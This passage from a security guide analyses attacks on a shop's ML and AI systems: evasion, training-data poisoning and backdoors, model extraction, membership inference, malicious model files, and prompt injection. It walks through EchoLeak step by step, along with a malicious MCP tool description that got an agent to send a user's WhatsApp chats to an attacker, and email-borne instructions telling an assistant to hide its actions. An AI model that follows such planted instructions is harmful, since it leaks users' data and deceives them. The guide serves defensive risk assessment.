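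Real thieves have less freedom than this. If they control only 20 of the 100 features, they can move the score by at most 0.1, and they can't alter the age of a customer's account at all. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that methods designed for images tend to produce impossible inputs when applied to network traffic and software. The "input sources" field for a model like this should therefore list the features an outsider can set.

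An attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can query the model, typically fewer than 1,000 times, to find a change to the input that fools it, and some need only the model's final decisions. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and try that attack on the real model.

In documented cases, attackers have often used much simpler methods. Researchers studied a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples it had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples, made by techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample excluded pages that fooled the detector completely, so the count doesn't measure how often evasion succeeded. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than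 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks or using other people's pictures.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered inputs during training and teach the model the right answers to them. It takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Many alternatives, including 13 published defences in one study, have failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Randomised smoothing, which uses the most likely prediction when noise is added to the input, comes with a mathematical guarantee, but typically only for some inputs and for changes up to a certain size. NIST (2026) cites a mathematical proof based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to support continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

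A cheaper option is for the shop to have a person review every order that scores between 1.5 and 2. If a thief can lower the score by at most 0.5, an order that starts above 2 can't fall below 1.5, so the reviewer will see every order altered to score below 2, along with plenty of honest ones. This works only if the 0.5 limit is right, and the shop would have to estimate that limit from the features it believes a thief can change.

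### Poisoned training data

Poisoning can make a model worse in general, make it wrong about a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. General damage usually shows up in accuracy tests, but a backdoored model can pass them because the testers don't know the trigger.

The fraud classifier learns from orders, which anyone can place. A fraud ring could make several hundred small, genuine purchases that share an unusual combination of features. The shop would correctly label them as legitimate, and the next version of the model might treat that combination as a sign of a legitimate order. The ring could then use the same combination with stolen cards, without having broken into any system or falsified a label.

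Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they list involved models that kept learning from outsiders' data, which gave attackers some of that control. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted slightly altered samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, which led to that family being misclassified. To find this kind of exposure, the shop's team has to follow the links from the model to its training set, and from there to everyone who can add a record.

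Developers can try to remove suspicious records before training, which works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. Two well-known methods did not work against backdoors in malware classifiers when the poisoned samples were correctly labelled, as the fraud ring's orders would be.

### The 250 documents

The shop can't check the data its two language models were trained on, and their developers probably collected much of it from the public web. Researchers used to describe poisoning by planted text as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe because even 0.1% of an enormous dataset is a lot of text for an attacker to plant.

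In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

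The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. How often the backdoor worked depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect.

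Gibberish is a mild form of harm, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The result still makes data filtering look like a weaker defence. If a filter removed 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant about 25,000 to get 250 through. That would take a lot of work, but 25,000 documents is a tiny fraction of the web.

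A company that rents a model or downloads one can do little about any of this except record which model it uses, so that it can act quickly if someone discovers a backdoor.

### Clean data that makes poison stronger

A company that fine-tunes a model controls the data, and might reasonably test a suspicious batch by training on that batch alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed how this test can fail.

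Clarke and colleagues told the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from data that doesn't show it, if the model started as a copy of the one that wrote the data. The team then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on these lists, either alone or together with clean lists that the ordinary model had written for other users.

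| Fine-tuning data | German answers to prompts mentioning Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones | 72% |

The third model never answered in German when the prompt had another name or no name. Extra training time doesn't explain the result, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for just as many steps produced no German. Removing the name from the training prompts eliminated the effect.

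Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so training could link German to either. It links German to the task, because that takes a smaller adjustment to the model, and the link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better predictor. In a simple regression model, the researchers expressed the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger as

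share = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the share is about 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. They chose those values for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 72% doesn't confirm the explanation.

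The effect also appears outside German and number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained an image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and labelled as 7. The classifier then read 9.8% of other patched digits as 7, and 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean digits to the training data. They also fine-tuned a language model on examples of a model cheating on its tasks, with a special instruction as the trigger. Before fine-tuning, 4.3% of answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned. This rose to 6.7% after fine-tuning on the cheating examples alone, and to 15.7% when the researchers mixed in clean examples.

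These findings seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that clean data made little difference. This is probably because their fine-tuning sets already included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned one, so the contrast was there from the start.

Clarke and colleagues used small models and data they poisoned themselves, so it's unclear how often this happens by accident or how well an attacker could exploit it. The clean data also has to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared.

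A company that combines fine-tuning data from several suppliers should still test the model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that contain each supplier's distinctive wording or tags. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising these features before mixing the data, though they haven't tested this. Either way, the dataset's inventory entry must record which supplier provided which examples.

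### Poisoned retrieval data

The refund assistant can give wrong answers even if nobody has tampered with its model. If someone changes the refund period on a returns page from 30 days to 300, the nightly job copies the error into the index and the assistant starts repeating it. This is easier to undo than damage to the model, because the shop only has to correct the page and refresh the index. If the planted text contains instructions for the model instead of false facts, the attack is prompt injection.

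The main defence is to restrict who can edit the source documents and to review their changes. Restricting access won't stop someone who has stolen the web agency's password, and a reviewer may not notice a plausible wrong number.

### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the answers to build a copy. If the shop's linear fraud model returned exact scores, 101 suitably chosen queries would be enough to solve for its 100 weights and any constant. When a model returns only "accept" or "decline", each answer reveals much less. An attacker generally can't copy a large neural network exactly, but can still build a model that makes similar decisions.

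The theft matters to the shop mainly because it makes evasion easier. A thief with a good copy could try thousands of fraudulent orders on it in private, then place only the one that works. Researchers took this approach with the security company Proofpoint's email protection system, training their own model to imitate it and using what they learned to get past the real one.

The usual defence is to limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around such measures. One way is to spread the queries over many accounts. The shop should withhold scores first, because doing so takes almost no effort and removes the 101-query shortcut. The "outward channels" field should record whether a model returns a score, a label or free text.

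### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a model's training data included a particular record. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on. The attacker submits someone's record, measures the error and guesses that the record was in the training set if the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on training records.

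In more accurate versions, the attacker trains additional models, some with the record and some without, to learn what the answers look like in each case. The attack can work even if the model returns only a label. In that case, the attacker submits many slightly altered copies of the record and sees how much alteration it takes to change the label.

The harm depends on the dataset. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. For the shop's fraud model, it mostly reveals that someone has shopped there. Related attacks can reconstruct parts of the training data or estimate what share of it has some sensitive characteristic. A language model may also repeat passages from its training text, which would be a serious problem if the shop had fine-tuned one on customers' complaints.

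Differential privacy is the main defence. Developers add a measured amount of noise during training so that no single record can affect the result much. The privacy budget, ε (unrelated to the ε in evasion), limits this effect. Under the simplest definition, including or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a budget of 0.1 allows a change of about 11%.

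Small privacy budgets make models less accurate, so organisations often choose large ones. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release. Under the simplest definition, that allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 300 million. The real leakage is probably far lower because this is a worst-case bound, but the formal guarantee alone provides very little assurance. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the model, for example by planting invented records in the training data and checking whether an attacker could detect them. Differential privacy doesn't prevent model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model.

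### Model files that run code

An attacker can skip this statistical work if someone at the company loads a malicious model file. Python programs have traditionally saved models in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run system commands. The commands run as soon as a program loads the file, with all of that program's permissions.

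In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two such models on Hugging Face. When loaded, they opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine. Hugging Face's scanner hadn't flagged them, partly because their creator had used an unusual type of compression.

The best defence is a format such as safetensors, which stores the model's numbers and their layout but no code. Companies also need to check the loading software, because some programs can download and run extra code from the model's repository whatever the file format. Even in a safe format, the numbers themselves can contain a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in ready-made models survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. As with signed datasets, a matching hash doesn't rule out a backdoor.

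The shop's fraud model is exposed here too, even though the shop built it. If the data scientists saved it as a pickle file, anyone who can replace that file can run code on the fraud server the next time the model loads. The inventory therefore needs to link the model to everyone who can write to the folder where it is stored.

### Three models, three kinds of exposure

| | Fraud classifier | Rented language model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
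|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls training | The shop | The provider | The original developer |
| Who controls the file | The shop | The provider | The shop's data scientist |
| Who can query it | Customers, by placing orders | Customers, through the assistant | Anyone on the internet |
| Evasion | Exposed | Exposed if the shop uses it to sort or score things | Exposed if the shop uses it to sort or score things |
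| Poisoning | Through orders used in retraining | Through the provider's training data or the shop's index | Through the developer's training data or a tampered file |
| Extraction | Possible, but each query is an order | Mainly the provider's loss | Nothing secret to copy |
| Privacy attacks | Could expose the shop's customers | Could expose people in the provider's data | Could expose people in the developer's data |
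| Malicious file | If someone replaces the shop's file | The provider's job to prevent | Exposed at every download |

Of these assets, the self-hosted model would be harmed least by extraction and most by a bad file. Its network exposure increases the risk from a bad file, because a stranger may be able to replace the model without going through the data scientist. Visitors to Elzer and colleagues' decoy servers tried to make such changes.

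The shop can't directly reduce most of the risks in the rented model's column, but it can choose a different provider, limit what customers can send, and protect its own index. It should also set a spending limit, because it pays for what the model processes, and attackers can send inputs designed to make a model use far more computing time than usual.

These classifications can change quickly. If the shop fine-tuned the rented model on past complaints, customers' messages would become training data. Customers could then poison the model, privacy attacks could expose information about them, and someone could copy the shop's fine-tuned version. The endpoint might look much the same in a cloud listing, so the team should reclassify a model whenever someone links it to a training set.

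## Prompt injection: which assets are exposed and how

A thief has to find the right input values to fool the shop's fraud model, but can attack the refund assistant with an ordinary sentence. This is because the assistant's language model receives its instructions and data as one text. Developers mark where the system prompt, the customer's message and the retrieved passages begin, and train models to prioritise the system prompt. But the markers are part of the same text, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

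Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of the top risks for language-model applications, said that prompt injection seemed largely avoidable when the list began, but he now considers it unavoidable.

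### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instructions in content that the application later passes to the model, usually while serving someone else.

| Route | Who can use it | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Typed message | Anyone who can use the assistant | A customer asks for a refund and adds instructions |
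| Web page or document | Anyone who can edit it | The web agency's login, in a thief's hands |
| Email or calendar invitation | Anyone who has the address | An invitation that the meeting-notes service reads |
| Image or recording | Anyone who can submit a file | Writing in a photo of a broken parcel |
| Memory | Anyone whose earlier text the agent saved | A saved note that the agent reads next week |
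| Tool response or description | Whoever runs the tool or supplies its data | A delivery firm's tracking message |

Some researchers reserve "prompt injection" for text from third parties. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) does so, and uses "jailbreak" for users' attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An inventory should cover both kinds of attacker, because a customer who talks a shop's assistant into an undeserved refund costs the shop as much as a stranger who plants the same request in a web page.

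A typed message normally affects one conversation, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) points out that text in an agent's memory or a RAG index can affect every later conversation that retrieves it. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and that one team used poisoned memory.

Tool descriptions are the easiest route to overlook. An agent reads a description of each available tool to choose between them, so whoever runs an MCP server can put text into the model's input before the agent has called the server. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025. The researchers built an MCP server that offered a "random fact of the day" and connected it to an agent that also used a genuine WhatsApp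 server. Their server later changed its tool description to instruct the agent to send the user's conversations to the attacker's phone number. The agent did this with the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved.

The inventory should therefore link both servers to the agent that uses them, and the team should recheck that agent whenever a description changes.

### Three conditions for serious harm

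Almost any asset with a language model can receive an injection, so a simple yes or no would put nearly all of them in the same category. The consequences depend on what surrounds the model, and the team can work these out from the links in the inventory. For each asset, it answers three questions:

1. Can untrusted content reach the model?
2. Can the model reach private data?
3. Can it send data out or change something?

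In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison called a narrower version of this combination the "lethal trifecta". He was concerned with data theft, so his version leaves out changes such as refunds and deletions.

The refund assistant meets all three conditions. The table shows what an attacker could do if the shop removed some of them.

| Untrusted content | Private data | Sending or changing | Worst likely result |
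|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A false or offensive answer |
| Yes | Yes | No | A misleading answer, but no data reaches the attacker |
| Yes | No | Yes | Undeserved refunds, or emails in the shop's name |
| No | Yes | Yes | No injection, although the model can still make an expensive mistake |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Theft of the customer table, as well as refunds |

The second row is harder to achieve than it looks, because a reply is itself a way of sending data out, and when the customer is the attacker, the reply goes to the attacker. An assistant that answers the public therefore always meets the third condition to some extent. The shop can only restrict the data that the model can reach, which limits what a reply could contain.

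The team answers the first question by following the links back from the model to everyone who can write something that ends up in its input. For the refund assistant, that path runs through the index and the nightly job to the outside web agency. "Untrusted" here should mean anyone without the authority to give the asset instructions, however reputable they are. The delivery firm may be honest, but the shop hasn't authorised it to order refunds.

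The conditions can also be spread over several assets. Suppose one agent reads outside emails and saves summaries, and another reads the summaries and pays invoices. Neither agent meets all the conditions alone, but a stranger's email can reach the payment tool through the summaries, so the team should apply the test to the whole path. If the team doesn't know the answer to one of the questions, it should assume "yes" until someone has checked.

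### Excessive agency

Excessive agency means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. The refund assistant has too many permissions, because "refund-svc" can read the full customer table but a refund needs only one customer's order. It would have too many functions if the refund tool could also cancel orders or change delivery addresses. It would have too much autonomy if it could refund an expensive television without anyone's approval.

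The ability to issue refunds at all isn't excessive, since that is what the assistant is for. But it still meets the third condition, so an asset with no excessive agency can be open to harmful injection. The shop can use the three questions to judge how bad an injection could be, and the idea of excessive agency to identify which part of that harm it could remove without losing anything it needs.

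According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's definition covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected or ambiguous model outputs as well as manipulated ones, so no attacker has to be involved. For example, an assistant can misread an order number and refund the wrong person.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at Aim Security discovered a vulnerability in January 2025 that met all three conditions in a widely used product. They called it EchoLeak. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out how it worked:

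1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary request to the human reader, and gets past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removes outside links from answers, but it misses the link format that the attacker has chosen.
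4. The employee's screen loads the image automatically, which sends the address and the data inside it. A security rule blocks images from unapproved sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service fetches the attacker's address, and the data arrives in the attacker's server log.

The employee doesn't click on anything and sees what looks like a broken image. The email also includes an instruction for Copilot not to mention it.

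Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair in that it worked on a real product, but the only known losses took place in tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the fault's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

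Removing any one condition would have prevented the theft. Copilot could have left outside emails out of its searches, kept internal files out of any answer that drew on such an email, or displayed answers without loading images, though each change would have made it less useful. The image matters most for an inventory because it let data out even though nobody had given Copilot a tool for sending data to strangers. A program that summarises complaints for the shop's managers may have no tools, but if its reports open in a browser that loads images, the team should record that as a way for data to leave.

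A related attack, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find private information in the inbox, add it to a web address and visit that address. The request came from the provider's servers, not the user's computer, so the company's device sensors and network logs could have missed it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. For agents that run at a vendor, the team has to ask the vendor how the agent can send data out, because the team may never see the traffic.

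### Prompts from a cloud provider

Prompt injection can come from cloud providers as well as attackers. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent other people's AI agents prompts that asked for sensitive local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said the prompts were part of its anti-abuse measures and that it would stop sending them.

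The shop developer's coding agent can read local files and contact online services, so it already meets the second and third conditions, and prompts like these would meet the first. A list of approved web addresses would be little help, because most companies would include a large cloud provider on it. Alibaba Cloud had a legitimate interest in detecting abuse, but that didn't entitle it to a stranger's files. The case is a good reason to judge content by whether its author is allowed to instruct the agent.

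On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, received its largest revision since its launch. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves responsibility for enforcing security from the protocol to the companies and developers who use it, and that tools that only watch network traffic will miss some of the resulting attacks. This is one practitioner's opinion, but a team can act on it with little effort by recording which version each MCP server uses and who is responsible for its access checks.

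### How often injection succeeds

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in indirect prompt injection with government institutes and AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 271,588 attempts from the competition, made by 464 people against 13 models. The models ran as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the reply to the user.

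Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of model matters, but even against Opus 4.5, people found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. The competitors could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that a real attacker might lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

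*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (August 2026), a test of one agent system, shows how much such figures depend on the scoring. Over 14,560 runs, one scoring method counted 5.6% as complete successes for the attacker and 2.0% as partial successes, while another counted 5.3% and 7.3%. A combined rate of "agents influenced by the attack" could therefore be 7.6% or 12.6% for the same runs.

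The a success rate of prompt injection also depends on the setting, so a team can't assume that a rate measured on one of its agents applies to another agent using the same model. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported, every attack failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards.

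By autumn 2026, attacks by human testers collected in Gray Swan's competition worked less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They then had groups of AI agents search for new injections, which worked reliably against models that had previously looked robust. More capable attacking models were more successful.

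The tests used harmless goals, such as making an agent that was booking a tutor also record someone's vital signs, and ran with the protections outside the Gemini models switched off. A model might have refused a plainly harmful request, so the results probably overstate the danger from a crude attack. They may not overstate the danger from a careful attack by much, because an attacker can combine innocent-looking steps into something harmful.

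### Why repetition matters

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 95% after 300. Sending 300 emails costs an attacker almost nothing, and an agent that reads a company's incoming mail may process thousands of outside messages a day.

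By the same formula, if 200 independent test attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be around 1.5%, because a rate that high would produce 200 failures in a row about 5% of the time.

Real attempts are rarely independent. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, starting with an existing injection and revising it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the revised ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. The table compares results for three of those agents, and for Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, with the formula's predictions from the first attempt alone.

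| Model | First attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95.4% |

The formula overestimates the risk for two of the models and greatly underestimates it for the other two. It overestimates when some tasks are much harder to attack than others, because repeated failures are concentrated on the hard ones, and underestimates when the attacker learns from each failure. Kimi K2 looked safer than Sonnet 5 on the first attempt but proved much weaker against a persistent attacker, so a team that chose between them on first-attempt scores would have chosen the wrong model.

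Attackers found it easier to change what an agent told its user than to make it change something in an application. With Sonnet 5, they succeeded on 40.6% of the tasks that involved an answer and 7.9% of those that involved a change in an application. The lower rate is somewhat reassuring for an organisation whose assistant issues refunds, but with Kimi K2 attackers succeeded on 91.4% of the tasks that involved a change.

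### OWASP's ranking and the missing incidents

These tests measure what attackers can do, but how often they do it is much less clear. The *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (OWASP, 2026), published in August, is the first edition to combine a practitioner vote with records of actual incidents. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in both earlier editions. Disclosure of sensitive information ranked second, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third.

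The project's leaders collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for software to classify. The leaders gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter, because they did not want one unusual year of data to override it. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

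OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti, which sells application security software, goes further and takes the low count to mean the defences are working.

That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried or if victims hadn't noticed, which is plausible when an agent can carry out a harmful action and then write a normal reply. Some injections may also be recorded under another name. Both official vulnerability records for EchoLeak describe it as information disclosure, which was the result of the prompt injection. A classifier that relied on the wording of such records could misclassify them.

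The success rates in *BrowseSafe++* are also hard to reconcile with OWASP's explanation. If a persistent attacker can beat most agents within 64 attempts, good defences can't fully explain the low count, unless few real attackers are that persistent.

Researchers could get better evidence by reclassifying the 6,639 incidents by cause as well as by result and counting how many involved injection. They could also compare companies that run similar agents but differ in how well they defend them. If OWASP is right, the weakly defended companies should suffer far more successful injections for the same number of attempts. Researchers could also use decoy agents, built like the decoy model servers of Elzer and colleagues, to measure how many attempts strangers make when nothing stops them.

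The security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detected indirect injections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles. This makes it more likely that attackers are trying. But better detection could account for some of the rise, and a count of detections doesn't measure how many injections got through. Until someone collects the missing evidence, the shop shouldn't use a low incident count to justify leaving the refund assistant as it is, or read first place in the ranking as an estimate of how likely an attack is.

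### What each defence can guarantee

| Defence | What it does | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Blocks text that resembles an injection | Nothing about wording that it fails to recognise |
| Model training | Makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions | Nothing about any single input |
| Permission limit | Refuses certain data or actions whatever the model's output | That a fooled model stays within the limit, if the limit is correct and other software enforces it |

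Filters are easy to add and stop crude attacks, but attackers can keep rewording their prompts. Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which researchers adapted their attacks to twelve popular defences and raised success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. That reduction is worthwhile, but too small to justify giving an agent access to the customer table.

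Training has been more effective. Dziemian and colleagues replayed their successful attacks against several models, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, attacks that had beaten the most robust model also worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model in the competition. A company that rents a model cannot control how it is trained, and the provider's next update may make it more or less resistant to attacks.

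Permission limits don't depend on the model recognising an attack. If "refund-svc" has no right to read the customer table, the database refuses the request no matter how persuasive the planted text was. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't do serious damage. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) lists Wilson's suggestions for doing this: read-only tools, requests that run with the individual user's own permissions, a separate program that checks each action against a policy, and human approval for anything hard to undo.

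Developers can also have an application work out the steps it needs from the customer's request before the model reads any returns page. Text on the page could then affect the wording of the answer, or perhaps the amount of a refund, but couldn't add a step such as sending an email. Dziemian and colleagues recommend this kind of separation. It suits refunds better than open-ended research, where the agent can't know its next step until it has read something.

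Even a strict limit can be bypassed. EchoLeak got past a list of approved sites because one of those sites would fetch any address on request. Human approval is weaker still if people approve a tool once and never check it again, as Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration showed.

Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objects to this approach. He told ReversingLabs that restricting agents also restricts their ability to find and repair their own weaknesses, and that companies would do better to detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. His argument has some force for an agent that maintains software, because nobody can review its behaviour in advance, but very little for the refund assistant, which gains nothing from being able to read every customer's address.

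The shop could remove that access, restrict emails to the address on the order, and have the refund function check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer. It could also allow only one automatic refund per order, up to $50. The assistant would be as vulnerable to injection as before, but 100 successful injections on 100 different orders would cost at most $5,000 in refunds. The shop can calculate that figure without knowing how often injection succeeds.

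## Model governance gaps: how to test for them

Tighter permissions can limit the shop's loss from 100 manipulated refunds to $5,000, but only while they stay in place. A developer might raise the $50 limit for a busy weekend and forget to lower it, or an administrator might copy the wrong rights to "refund-svc" again. Whether anyone notices depends on how the company manages the assistant. Five tests find most of the important gaps in that management.

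Each test has a yes-or-no answer, and the answer is yes only if somebody can produce the evidence. A missing fact counts as a governance gap, whereas in a check of an asset's exposure to attack it would only leave the team unsure. For example, a model has a governance gap if nobody can find out who owns it in a quiet week, because they are unlikely to find out during an incident.

| Test | Evidence that passes | What looks like evidence but isn't | What failure makes possible |
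|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | A current employee accepts the role and can switch the asset off | An old label in the cloud account, a team name, a shared mailbox | Warnings go unread, and nobody has the authority to stop the asset |
| Approved purpose and risk tier | A dated decision that names the use, the data and the permitted actions, with a reason for the tier | A purchase order, or approval of the same product for another use | The asset takes on riskier work without a review |
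| Recorded origin of model and data | The supplier, the exact release, a matching hash for any file, and the source of each dataset | A file name, or a publisher's summary of another release | When a model or dataset turns out to be bad, nobody knows which assets use it |
| Security test of the running version | A dated report whose model, prompt, tools and settings match the live ones | The provider's own test of the model, or a report on an older version | The team relies on defences that may no longer work |
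| Logs and a retirement procedure | A reviewer can trace a recent action from request to result, and the procedure lists everything to remove | A logging switch set to "on", or a deleted web page | Nobody can reconstruct an incident, and old keys keep working |

### Ownership and approval

To test ownership, the team sends the listed owner one message asking them to confirm that the asset is theirs and explain how they would switch it off. The refund assistant currently fails because its entry names a team, "Customer-service engineering", and the owner must be a person who can be reached at night. Someone in that team has to accept ownership.

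A published register can hide the fact that a use of AI has no owner. Under the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), US federal agencies should provide an email address for each use of AI, but they may replace it with a general enquiries address in the public version. That's reasonable for the public, but a general address doesn't establish that the use has an owner.

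Approval is harder to judge, because a company can pass by choosing a convenient risk tier. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to put extra controls on "high-impact" AI. The National Law Review describes this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that have a legal or other significant effect, for example on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the controls in place or stop using the AI.

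FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, which exempted them from the controls. The new labels may well be right, since an office assistant doesn't usually decide anyone's rights. But an outsider who sees only the label can't tell whether the agency corrected a mistake or avoided an obligation. The test should therefore require a written reason for the tier, and anyone who lowers the tier should have to state what changed in the use or what was wrong with the earlier reasoning.

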